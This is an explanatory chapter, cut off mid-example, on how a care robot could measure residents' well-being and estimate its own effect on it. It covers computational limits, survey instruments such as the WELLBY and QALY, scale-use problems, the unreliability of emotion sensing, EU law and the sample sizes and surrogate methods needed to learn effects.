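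Without an oracle, the machine also has to predict the results of its actions, which Utilibot would do with Bayesian networks. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n², and most computer scientists believe none exists. Stenseke points out that approximating them is also NP-hard. The calculation is quick if the network has a simple structure, such as a chain in which each variable affects only the next. But health and household hazards don't form a chain, and a designer who simplifies the network to make it faster may remove a real cause of injury.

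The planned upgrade to Utilibot 2.0 would make planning even harder. If the robot cannot observe everything and must plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. If the future is limited, an algorithm exists, but it is not practical in general.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but he is mainly concerned with exact solutions to the worst cases, and he notes that small problems remain manageable. Following duties and learning virtues also lead to problems that no machine can solve efficiently in general, so the result counts against those approaches as well as consequentialism. The medication robot has three actions and can compare them instantly. Its difficulty is a lack of information about how likely the resident is to remember her tablet, which a faster computer would not provide.

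It is also unclear how much more computation consequentialism requires than its rivals. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, cite an analysis in which the time needed to judge a plan by the acts it contains grows only in proportion to the plan's length, while judging it by utilitarian standards is far harder. They also cite an earlier analysis that found both approaches equally hard in the worst case. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, proposed a formal framework for analysing how much computation moral problems require, which they contrast with the traditional modelling of moral thought as adherence to a fixed theory.

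Storing the results of earlier calculations as rules can reduce the computation needed. Stenseke and Balkenius compared three programs in a simulated world with ten situations, where each available action had a fixed value between −40 and +40 that the programs did not know at first. The first program tried every action in a situation, recorded the values, and compared them all each time the situation came up again. The second chose the first action it found with a positive value, which was much faster but gave only satisfactory results. The third tried every action once, then stored the best one as a rule, such as "in situation X, do Y". It did as well as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

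This supports the earlier suggestion that a robot whose standard is well-being might do best by following rules. But the simulated world was unusually favorable to rules, because the same action always had the same value. A rule about when to remind the resident, by contrast, could become outdated as soon as her sister started phoning at a different time. The programs also learned by trying every action, including those worth −40. Nobody would let a care robot test what happens if it never reminds a resident, so its designers would have to get their rules from simulations or from records of nurses' past mistakes.

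## How can a person's well-being be measured?

The designers of a care robot need to know how the residents it looks after are faring, both to set its utilities and to compare versions of the robot. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so they need a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for it. Most proxies come from asking people questions, and the best question depends on the account of well-being. A hedonist would ask how the resident felt from moment to moment, a desire theorist whether her life is going as she wants, and a eudaimonist whether she still makes decisions and uses her abilities.

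### Feelings as they happen

Experienced utility adds up good and bad moments, so the most direct way to estimate it is to ask people during those moments. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson developed experience sampling with pagers in the 1970s. A device prompts people at random times of day, and they report what they are doing and how they feel. If n prompts fall at random in a waking day of length T, the day's total utility is roughly

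U ≈ T × (v(u₁) + v(u₂) + … + v(uₙ)) / n

where u₁ to uₙ are the ratings and v converts them into amounts that can be added, as in the formula of Kahneman and colleagues. A few prompts give only a rough estimate. If the resident's converted ratings typically vary by 2 points around their average, six prompts fix a day's average to within about 0.8 points (2 ÷ √6), and 42 prompts fix a week's to within about 0.3.

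Each answer takes less than a minute, but the prompts interrupt the resident six times a day. It would also be hard to keep them random if the robot tried to avoid inconvenient times. If it never asked while she was on the phone to her sister, it would miss some of her best moments and underestimate how good her days are.

The day reconstruction method avoids interrupting people during the day. Kahneman, Krueger and others introduced it in 2004 with a study of 909 employed women in Texas. Each woman divided the previous day into episodes and recorded when each began and ended, what she was doing, who was with her and how she felt. Commuting was among the worst parts of the day and socialising among the best. The questionnaire took 45 to 75 minutes, which is too long for a robot to ask anyone to complete every day.

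A shorter version adds a pleasantness rating to each entry in an ordinary activity diary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes such a diary in *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), its standard questions for government surveys. People rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant), which adds about five minutes to filling in the diary. Kahneman and Krueger proposed summarising such data with a U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. If the resident found four of her sixteen waking hours unpleasant, her U-index would be 25%. The index requires only that she can tell pleasant from unpleasant, but it counts an hour of boredom the same as an hour of agony.

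The OECD also has a three-minute set of questions about how often people felt happy, worried, calm or sad the day before. It advises against using these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, because any one person may have had an unusual day. A robot with one resident could instead ask her on many different days.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

The most widely used measure of well-being is a single question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). According to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), close to 90% of OECD countries included a question on life satisfaction in national surveys by 2023. The answer is a judgement rather than a report of mood, and it may reflect how closely people's lives match their hopes. The measure therefore fits the desire account better than hedonism,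 although someone may be satisfied because she has stopped wanting much.

The question takes seconds to answer, and the OECD recommends asking it at least once a year. Asking it every day would add little, since "these days" in its wording covers a longer period.

British officials use people's ratings of their life satisfaction to value public projects. A WELLBY, or wellbeing year, is a change of one point in life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury based the lower end on its existing value for a year of healthy life, and the upper end on research into what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. Its *The Green Book* (2026) keeps the definition and refers to the supplementary guidance for the monetary value. According to Hansard's *Green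 Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), when an MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she cited the 2021 document and announced no revision.

Suppose a robot reminds a resident to take her tablets, so she no longer worries about them. Her life satisfaction is 0.2 points higher for the first three months, then 0.1 points higher for the next nine as she gets used to the robot. These figures are made up.

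- Months 1 to 3: 0.2 × 0.25 years = 0.05 WELLBYs
- Months 4 to 12: 0.1 × 0.75 years = 0.075 WELLBYs
- Total: 0.125 WELLBYs × £13,000 = £1,625

The range is £1,250 to £2,000. If the robot cost £1,500 a year in the same prices, it would be worth buying at the central value but not at the lowest. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics values a WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices, which would raise the total to £1,990.

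An improvement of 0.2 points is larger than it sounds. *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (World Wellbeing Movement, 2026) reports that average life satisfaction in the UK fell by 0.2 between 2019 and 2025, to 7.51, and that losing a spouse or a job goes with an average drop of 0.7. But the resident answers in whole numbers, so a change of 0.2 shows up only in an average. If her answers varied by about a point from month to month for other reasons, a standard statistical test would need about 390 monthly answers with the robot and 390 without it to detect the change, which would take 65 years to collect. The WELLBY works for public projects because officials can average over thousands of people.

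It is even less useful for judging a single reminder. Suppose a ten-minute interruption cut the resident's life satisfaction from 10 to 0, and she recovered as soon as it ended. The loss would be 10 points for 10 of the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.0002 WELLBYs, worth £2.47. HM Treasury warns that life satisfaction is unlikely to register one-off events such as a trip to the cinema, and suggests momentary measures instead.

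### Questionnaires about functioning and capability

The psychologist Carol Ryff wrote the best-known questionnaire for the eudaimonic account. It covers autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, good relationships, purpose and self-acceptance. People say how far they agree with statements such as "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing and growth." The longest versions have more than 80 statements. A common short version has 18, three for each topic, and takes a few minutes.

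The OECD has a five-question set on eudaimonia that takes about three minutes to answer. One item is "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life." The set covers autonomy and competence, two of the three psychological needs that Ryan and Deci identify. The third, relatedness, is covered only by separate questions about social contact. A designer who used the set alone could miss the harm done when a companion robot displaces human visitors.

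PERMA is the psychologist Martin Seligman's list of five elements of well-being, which are positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Butler and Kern published a questionnaire for it in 2016, with 23 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10. One question is how often you become absorbed in what you are doing. Designers could use PERMA as an objective list, since each element gets a separate score, but they would still have to decide how much accomplishment makes up for a lost friend.

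Capability questionnaires are based on the economist Amartya Sen's argument that assessments of people's lives should consider what they are able to do and be. ICECAP-O, which British researchers designed for older people, has five questions, on love and friendship, thinking about the future, doing things that make you feel valued, enjoyment, and independence. The four answers to the first question range from being able to have all the love and friendship you want to being unable to have any. Researchers convert the five answers into one number between 0 and 1, using weights from a survey of older people. If a robot did all of a man's chores, his score would probably fall if he could no longer look after himself, but not if he still could and chose to rest.

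All these questionnaires depend on what people believe about their lives. A resident fooled by a robot's imitation of her sister might report excellent relationships. A robot built on the objective-list account therefore also needs records of who visited or telephoned.

### Health and the quality-adjusted life year

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines how long people live with how healthy they are. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in a health state valued at 0.8 counts as 0.8 QALYs, death counts as 0, and states that people consider worse than death have negative values. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, uses QALYs to decide which treatments the health service in England should pay for. In April 2026, NICE (2026) raised its usual cost limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY gained.

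The health scores usually come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about a person's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on the day they answer. The current version has five possible answers to each question, so there are 3,125 health states. A mathematical model that NICE calls a value set turns each state into a number based on the general public's preferences. In one common method, people imagine living for ten years in a state and say how many years in full health would be equally good. If they say eight, the state is worth 0.8.

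The QALY therefore combines the patient's description of her health with the public's judgement of how much it matters. It could compare the resident's dizziness with her risk of a stroke, which Utilibot's scale of vital signs could not do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her tablets lower her chance of a stroke over the next ten years by 4 percentage points, and that a stroke would lose her 4 QALYs. The benefit of the tablets is 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 QALYs. If dizziness makes each year 0.02 worse, she loses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 QALYs and would do better without the tablets. If it makes each year only 0.01 worse, she loses 0.1 QALYs and should take them. Real value sets must also be precise enough to distinguish differences this small.

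NICE is changing its value set. According to NICE's *Better data for better decisions*, the old one rests on data from the early 1990s and a version of the questionnaire with only three answers per question. The trade body ABPI, in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed the switch on 27 August 2026. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) reports that researchers reran 39 past decisions with the new weights and found that cancer drugs gained 12.5% more QALYs on average. NICE gives a 37% fall in QALYs gained for drugs that improved life with other conditions without extending it. The drugs and the patients were the same in both calculations. If the new weights reduced the QALYs the resident loses to dizziness by 37% and left the loss from a stroke unchanged, her ten-year loss from dizziness would fall from 0.2 to 0.126 QALYs, and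 the robot should start recommending the tablets again.

### When memory and the moment disagree

If people judge a whole day the way they judged the cold-water trials, a robot that asks "How was your day?" each evening might learn mostly about the day's worst part and its end.

Patients show the same pattern outside the laboratory. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 people to rate their pain throughout a colonoscopy, and 133 to do so during a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. Patients' later judgements of the total pain correlated with their pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes. They did not remember long procedures as much worse than short ones. Alaybek and others (2022) combined many such studies and found that people's overall ratings had a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of the peak and the end, but only about 0.03 with duration.

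The same analysis found that the average of all the moments predicted overall ratings about as well as the peak and end did. So a rating given in the evening is a reasonable guide to how intense the day's feelings were, but a poor one to how long they lasted. The robot could partly correct this by asking which activities were painful and timing them itself.

Memory may also influence what people do next more than the experience itself does. Wirtz and others (2003) followed students before, during and after a spring-break holiday, and found that their desire to repeat the holiday depended on how they remembered it, not on how they had felt during it. If the resident remembers her exercises as horrible, she may refuse to do them tomorrow, even if her ratings during the session were fairly good.

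### Adaptation

People often get used to changes in their lives, so a measure taken soon after a change may exaggerate its lasting effect. In a 1978 study, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 of their neighbours and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the neighbours at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The difference between winners and neighbours was too small to count as evidence that winning had made them happier. The accident victims' ratings were clearly lower, although popular accounts often say they were as happy as everyone else. The samples were small, and nobody had measured these people's happiness before the events.

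Studies that follow people for years show that they adapt to some changes more than others. HM Treasury's review finds that people adapt to promotions and to much of the gain from a higher income, but stay less satisfied while they are unemployed. People also adapt little to noise or anything else that regularly draws their attention. On this evidence, the resident might soon stop noticing a robot in the corner of the room but stay annoyed by one that beeps.

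Riis and others (2005) used experience sampling to test whether people adapt to illness. They gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people, and prompted them to report their mood throughout a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy group, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. This creates a problem for the QALY, because healthy members of the public supply most of its weights by imagining illnesses they don't have. Patients' own ratings would avoid that mistake, but a treatment might then seem to achieve little simply because patients had learned to live without it.

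A stable rating can also hide a change in what the numbers mean. The woman who has stopped going to the park may say "7" both before and after breaking her hip because she now compares herself with other people her age. Prati and Senik (2025) argue that this has happened to whole countries. In old American surveys, people rated their present lives above their past ones, yet average ratings barely rose over the decades. Both findings could be right if people were shifting the scale as their lives improved, and their corrected figures show well-being rising substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. The correction depends on people remembering earlier years accurately, which the cold-water experiment gives some reason to doubt. The robot could collect the same kind of evidence by asking the resident how satisfied she was a year ago and comparing her answer with the rating she gave then.

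### Differences in how people use scales

Two people who feel the same may give different ratings, for instance because one of them never gives a 10. Benjamin and others (2023) tested this by giving about 3,350 online workers calibration questions, which had the same correct answer for everyone. The answers still differed substantially, in ways related to age and other characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some of the standard results about well-being but not others.

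HM Treasury's method assumes that a one-point change means the same for everybody, and that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. A robot that compares only the resident's own scores needs just the second assumption, provided she uses the scale consistently. Comparing her scores with those of the nurse's other patients would require both assumptions and also raises moral questions.

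The way someone asks can also affect the answer. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. A later review by Schimmack and Oishi (2005) found that question order usually makes only a small difference. The OECD still recommends asking about life satisfaction early, and not straight after questions about health or money. It also reports that people give higher ratings by telephone than face to face, and lower ones online. Just after a reminder would be a bad time for the medication robot to ask, because the resident is thinking about her blood pressure and is annoyed with the robot.

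### Can relabelling the scale reverse a result?

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that answers on such scales almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. The answers put people in order, but the distances between them are unknown. Suppose the resident tries two reminder schedules for four weeks each and rates every week:

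| Schedule | Answers | Average | Average if "8" really means 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3, 3, 8, 8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Schedule A scores higher with the original numbers, and B scores higher with the relabelled ones. Both sets put her answers in the same order, so nothing she said shows which set is right.

Bond and Lang show that this can happen very generally. Suppose that happiness h in a group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Replacing h with e^(ch), for any positive number c, keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the top of the scale. The group's new average is

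e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

The spread σ now affects the average, and its influence grows with c. If group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, B has the higher average once c is above 0.8. If the group with the lower mean has the smaller spread, the ranking is reversed instead by replacing h with −e^(−ch), which stretches the bottom of the scale. Neither change can reverse the ranking if the groups have exactly equal spreads. Bond and Lang reversed standard findings in nine areas of research, including how happiness changes with age and how disability affects it.

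One reply is that some possible relabellings are implausible. Andrew Oswald (2008) asked people to mark how tall they were on a line with no numbers, and found that their marks rose roughly in proportion to their measured heights. If people use happiness scales in a similar way, the extreme stretching that many reversals require is unlikely. But people can compare their height with other people's by sight, which they cannot do with feelings.

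Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested whether people's ratings of their feelings predicted what they did later, using surveys that had followed tens of thousands of people in three countries, over four decades in all. People who gave low ratings were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go into hospital. A single rating predicted these events better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. Each step down the scale went with a roughly equal increase in the chance of leaving. The OECD cites this research in its 2025 guidelines, along with older findings that dissatisfaction predicts resignations and divorces.

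This is good evidence that the numbers carry information, since made-up answers would not predict divorces years later. It is weaker evidence that the steps between the numbers are equal, because the chance of leaving a job might rise unevenly as well-being falls, and an uneven scale could then produce a straight line by accident. The 0-to-10 scales that the OECD prefers help a little, because people are more likely to treat numbers as equally spaced than they are to treat labels such as "fairly satisfied" that way.

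Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) suggest measuring how quickly people answer. Someone far above the boundary between "happy" and "unhappy" should choose "happy" faster than someone just above it, so response times can reveal differences in happiness between people who give the same answer. A robot could easily time the resident's answers, though it would have to allow for her hearing and for whatever else she was doing.

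Designers can also check whether their results depend on the steps of the scale being equal. If, for every number on the scale, schedule A gives at least as many answers at or above that number as schedule B does, then no relabelling that keeps the answers in order can put B ahead. For example, answers of 6, 6, 8 and 8 beat 3, 3, 8 and 8. Bond and Lang would object that the weeks rated 8 under B might have been better than the weeks rated 8 under A. For a choice between reminder schedules, that seems too unlikely to matter unless there is a particular reason to believe it.

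### What asking costs the person

A robot chooses actions many times a day, but most of these instruments are designed for use every few months or years. The table gives realistic limits for a resident who is willing to answer.

| Instrument | Best fit | How often | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | Hedonism | Several times a day, for a week or two | Under a minute each, plus the interruption |
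| Full day reconstruction | Hedonism | A few days a year | 45 to 75 minutes |
| Rating activities in a diary | Hedonism | A few days a month | 5 minutes, plus keeping the diary |
| Life satisfaction | Desire account | Every few months | Seconds |
| Ryff, 18 statements | Eudaimonic account | Once or twice a year | A few minutes |
| PERMA, 23 questions | Objective list | Once or twice a year | About 5 minutes |
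| ICECAP-O | Objective list or eudaimonic account | Every few months | A few minutes |
| EQ-5D | Health, on any account | Weekly, or daily during an illness | A minute or two |

Only experience sampling can measure well-being nearly as often as a robot makes decisions, and it burdens the person the most over time. If each prompt lowered the resident's well-being by even half a point on the scale of the original worked example, six prompts a day would lower it by 21 points a week, more than the difference between taking one tablet and missing it. The robot could run the prompts for a week, use the results to adjust its estimates, and then stop prompting her for several months.

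The WHO-5 is a compromise. It consists of five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed". Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by 4 to give a score out of 100. If the resident's answers were 4, 3, 2, 3 and 2, she would score 56. The OECD counts people who score below 50 as having low positive mental health, so she would be just above that level. Answering once a fortnight would take her about two minutes and could alert the nurse to a gradual decline, although the scores would not show whether the reminders had caused it.

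None of these methods work for people who cannot answer questions. The OECD rules out asking one member of a household about another's subjective well-being, but for people with severe dementia there may be no alternative to asking a carer. The EQ-5D has versions that a relative or nurse can complete, though their answers are more reliable about whether someone can walk than about whether she is anxious. For the woman with the robot seal, a carer's notes on when she smiles, cries or pushes the seal away may be better evidence than any questionnaire, and sensors might add useful data.

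## Can a robot tell what its own actions do to someone's well-being?

If the robot could read the resident's mood from her face or pulse, it would need to ask her fewer questions. But it could know how she feels without knowing why. If she is cheerful at nine o'clock, the robot's tactful reminder may have helped, or her sister may have told her some good news. To learn from its actions, the robot has to read her present state and then work out how much of any change it caused.

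### Faces

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) found in their review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer the emotion from the face. They cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared, on average, in only about 19% of emotional events. Many people, including some who sell emotion-detecting software, nonetheless assume that each emotion has its own facial expression.

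People also make these faces for other reasons. A smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes supposedly shows real happiness, but among judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in another smiled this way. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

Most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion, so a robot's designers would have to guess. Suppose the resident is sad 10% of the time, and frowns in 19% of her sad moments and 5% of the others. The robot would miss 81% of her sadness. When it did see a frown, the probability that she was sad would be

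(0.1 × 0.19) / (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.30

so it would be wrong about 70% of the time.

Knowing the situation should help the robot judge what a face expresses. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise produced even moderately consistent faces. Viewers' judgements of the photographs also varied with the context. The robot often knows some of this context, such as that the resident is on the phone to her sister. It should be more careful with people whose culture isn't represented in its training data. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence that the Hadza of northern Tanzania read emotions in faces as they would if expressions were universal.

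### Heart rate, movement and voice

A watch can take readings all day without interrupting anyone. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared these readings with 781 Dutch students' reports of how they felt and slept. For three months, the students wore a Garmin watch and answered four short surveys a day. When a student's reported stress rose by one standard deviation, the watch's stress score rose by only 0.026 of a standard deviation. The link between reported tiredness and the watch's energy score was also weak, at −0.082. The link was stronger for sleep, at 0.26. When a student rated a night's sleep one point higher on a seven-point scale, the watch recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep.

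The results varied widely between students. If individual results for stress followed a bell curve with the spread that Siepe and colleagues estimated, about 35% of students would have a watch score that went down as their reported stress went up. A robot that relied on the average relationship would systematically misread those students.

Siepe and colleagues suggest that the watch detects arousal, which does not show whether a feeling is good or bad, since excitement can raise the heart rate just as worry does. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of research on students, describes a study in which the Garmin stress score was associated with positive moods but not with intense negative ones. The medication robot might therefore mistake a pleasant conversation for a stressful one and interrupt to help. The students' answers may also be part of the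 problem, because people can interpret a single question about stress differently.

Other studies report much higher accuracy. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists one of 32 people that classified stress from heart signals with up to 94% accuracy, and one of 30 students that reached 95 to 99% using heart and brain signals. But the students wore the sensors for about 45 minutes while solving Sudoku puzzles in three different settings, and each rated their stress only three times. A program could score well on such a test partly by recognising the setting, and the resident's ordinary week isn't so clearly divided.

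Sensors are more useful for detecting bodily events than feelings. A motion sensor can detect a fall, a restless night or a gradual decline in walking. A loud, fast voice is as ambiguous as a fast pulse, since people speak that way both when they are angry and when they are delighted. The resident's words are usually clearer. The robot can learn more about its last reminder from "Stop nagging me" than from her heart rate, though she may be too polite to say it.

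### Predicting how a situation will feel

No sensor can measure how an action will make the resident feel. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained programs to predict people's reactions to a scene. About 13 people watched each of 61,046 short silent videos and chose from 27 emotions. The best program's top guess was among the viewers' three strongest emotions for 68.9% of the videos, compared with 35.7% for always guessing amusement.

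The team also asked nine people which of two videos was more pleasant. They trained a program to give each video a score f, so that the probability of video j being more pleasant than video i was

1 / (1 + e^(−(f(j) − f(i))))

It picked the more pleasant video in 86.7% of pairs, but ordered sets of three or four videos correctly only 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

The gap between two of these scores reflects how confident the program is about which video people would prefer, but the robot needs utilities, which reflect how much they would prefer it. Almost everyone would rather have a clean cup than a stained one, even if only slightly, so the gap between the cups could be as large as the gap between a good day and a broken hip. The team also discarded every pair on which fewer than eight of the nine viewers agreed, but people disagree about questions such as whether a reminder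 is worth an interruption. Mazeika and colleagues discourage using their data in deployed systems or to predict individuals' reactions.

Other programs try to predict life satisfaction from facts about a person. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy, but a macro F1-score, which weights small and large groups equally, of only 73%. If there were two groups and the program's F1-score was 97% on the larger, it would be only about 49% on the smaller. When most people are satisfied, a program can be accurate overall while predicting poorly for those who are not.

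Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four language models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted life satisfaction on a ten-point scale from facts such as a person's income, health and marital status. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, a standard statistical method. All the models were least accurate for the least satisfied people. They also understated the differences between countries. Adjusted for personal circumstances, the actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, while the differences the models predicted mostly lay between −0.5 and +0.5.

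Newer and larger language models may do better than these four, but the models' mistakes about causes would matter in a care robot even if their average error were smaller. They gave too little weight to how free people felt, so a robot that relied on them might underestimate the harm of making a resident's decisions for her. Their predictions also seemed to depend on wording. Researchers gave the models fabricated findings about made-up experiences, such as having a dinosaur companion, and three models' predictions then shifted smoothly as the wording of new questions came closer to one finding or another. Helping a man with the washing-up and doing it for him can be described in similar words, but they could have opposite effects on him if he wants to stay independent.

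### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of this sensing. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f), quoted in Marassi's 2025 article for Wolters Kluwer, has banned selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *Teaching without emotions*, the Act's reasons include that such inferences are unreliable and that they are hard to resist when one side has much more power.

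Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a system may note that a job candidate is smiling but may not infer that the candidate is happy, according to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The same limit applies to inferring emotions from posture or from how someone types, but not from written text.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban does not cover every use of emotion recognition. The resident's flat is her home, so the ban would not normally stop the robot from inferring her mood there. But the flat is also the nurse's workplace when she visits. If the robot inferred irritation from the nurse's voice, it might break the law unless an exception applied. A robot that has to consider the nurse's well-being as well as the resident's may therefore have to ask the nurse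 how she is feeling.

### One action among millions

Even perfect sensors would not show which action had caused a change. Suppose the resident's life satisfaction rises from 7 to 8 in three months. If the robot picks an action every second for 16 hours a day, it will have picked about 5.2 million by then. Visits, colds and good weather may also have affected her satisfaction.

The robot's own habits can make its records misleading. If it rings the nurse mainly on bad days, days with a visit will look worse than days without one, even if the visits help. The standard remedy is to choose at random between two reasonable options, so that the days or people who get each are alike on average. Researchers can then estimate how many people they need in each group:

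n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ is the effect to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2, detecting an effect of 0.2 points requires 16 × 4 / 0.04 = 1,600 people in each group.

| Effect on life satisfaction | People needed in each group |
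|---|---|
| 0.4 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 160,000 |

Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare a change of 0.4 points to the effect of unemployment or marriage. Few of a robot's habits will affect well-being that much, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so a household robot cannot learn such effects from one user.

A robot can learn about large, immediate effects. If an interruption lowers the resident's rating of the moment by 3 points, and her ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the same formula gives 16 × 4 / 9, or about seven interrupted calls and seven uninterrupted ones. The robot needs longer to learn whether an immediate reminder makes her more likely to take her tablet. If the true chances are 0.9 with an immediate reminder and 0.8 with a delayed one, it would need about 200 mornings of each, or 13 months in total. Both figures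 assume that one morning doesn't affect the next. If an interruption still annoys her the next day, the robot will underestimate its effect.

### Linking quick signals to slow outcomes

Researchers who cannot wait for an outcome often use an earlier sign of it, called a surrogate. Cancer trials, for example, may measure the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such signs into one prediction. Their method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that records the action and the quick signals but not the slow outcome. The other records the signals and the outcome for many people but not the action. From the second set, they estimate

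μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average outcome Y among people with signals s and background x. They then calculate μ for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' averages is the estimated effect of the action.

For care robots, the outcome might be life satisfaction a year later, and the signals might be the share of tablets taken and a weekly rating of calmness. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that data on 20,000 older people link each extra 10 percentage points of tablets taken to 0.02 points more life satisfaction a year later, and each extra point of calmness to 0.15 points more. In an experiment, robots that wait for telephone calls to end lower the share of tablets taken by 10 percentage points but raise calmness by 0.4 points. The predicted effect of waiting on life satisfaction is −0.02 + 0.4 × 0.15 = +0.04 points. If life satisfaction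 and calmness both have a standard deviation of 2, detecting this effect directly would take 40,000 people in each group, while detecting the change in calmness would take 400.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and fitted the model to data from three others. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

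The method depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same background, those who get the action would otherwise have fared the same as those who don't. Choosing at random ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the action affects the outcome only through the signals. Once the signals and the person's background are known, knowing which action the robot took adds nothing to the prediction.
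- Comparability: people with the same signals and background have the same average outcome in both sets of data.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Suppose a companion robot keeps people calm, but they gradually stop seeing their friends and are lonely a year later. Nobody could have predicted the loneliness from how calm they were in the first few weeks. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers cannot detect this mistake from the two sets of data, because neither contains the action, the signals and the outcome together. They recommend building a library of signals that correctly predicted long-term results in several earlier experiments.

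Hidden causes can bias the model's estimates even if the signals capture an action's whole effect on well-being. For example, good health may make people both calmer and more satisfied, in which case making someone calmer would improve her life less than the model predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. Designers can include health in the model, but not causes that nobody has measured.

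Online platforms have the most practical experience with this problem. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a long-term outcome, which is an early measurement of that same outcome.

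The exceptions are more worrying for a care robot. When Facebook switched off some of its clickbait filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Similarly, a robot that reminds the resident about her tablets too often might get her to take them more reliably for a month, but then annoy her enough that she unplugs it. These experiments measured how much people used a service, not how well their lives went, so they cannot show how often short-term and long-term effects on well-being conflict. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

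### Unusual people

A model fitted on many people can be wrong about a minority, and sometimes the minority's losses reverse the overall result. Suppose a robot starts chatting to 100 residents every morning. Eighty have plenty of company, and twenty are isolated and find the chats hollow.

| | 80 residents with company | 20 isolated residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of chats on cheerfulness | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
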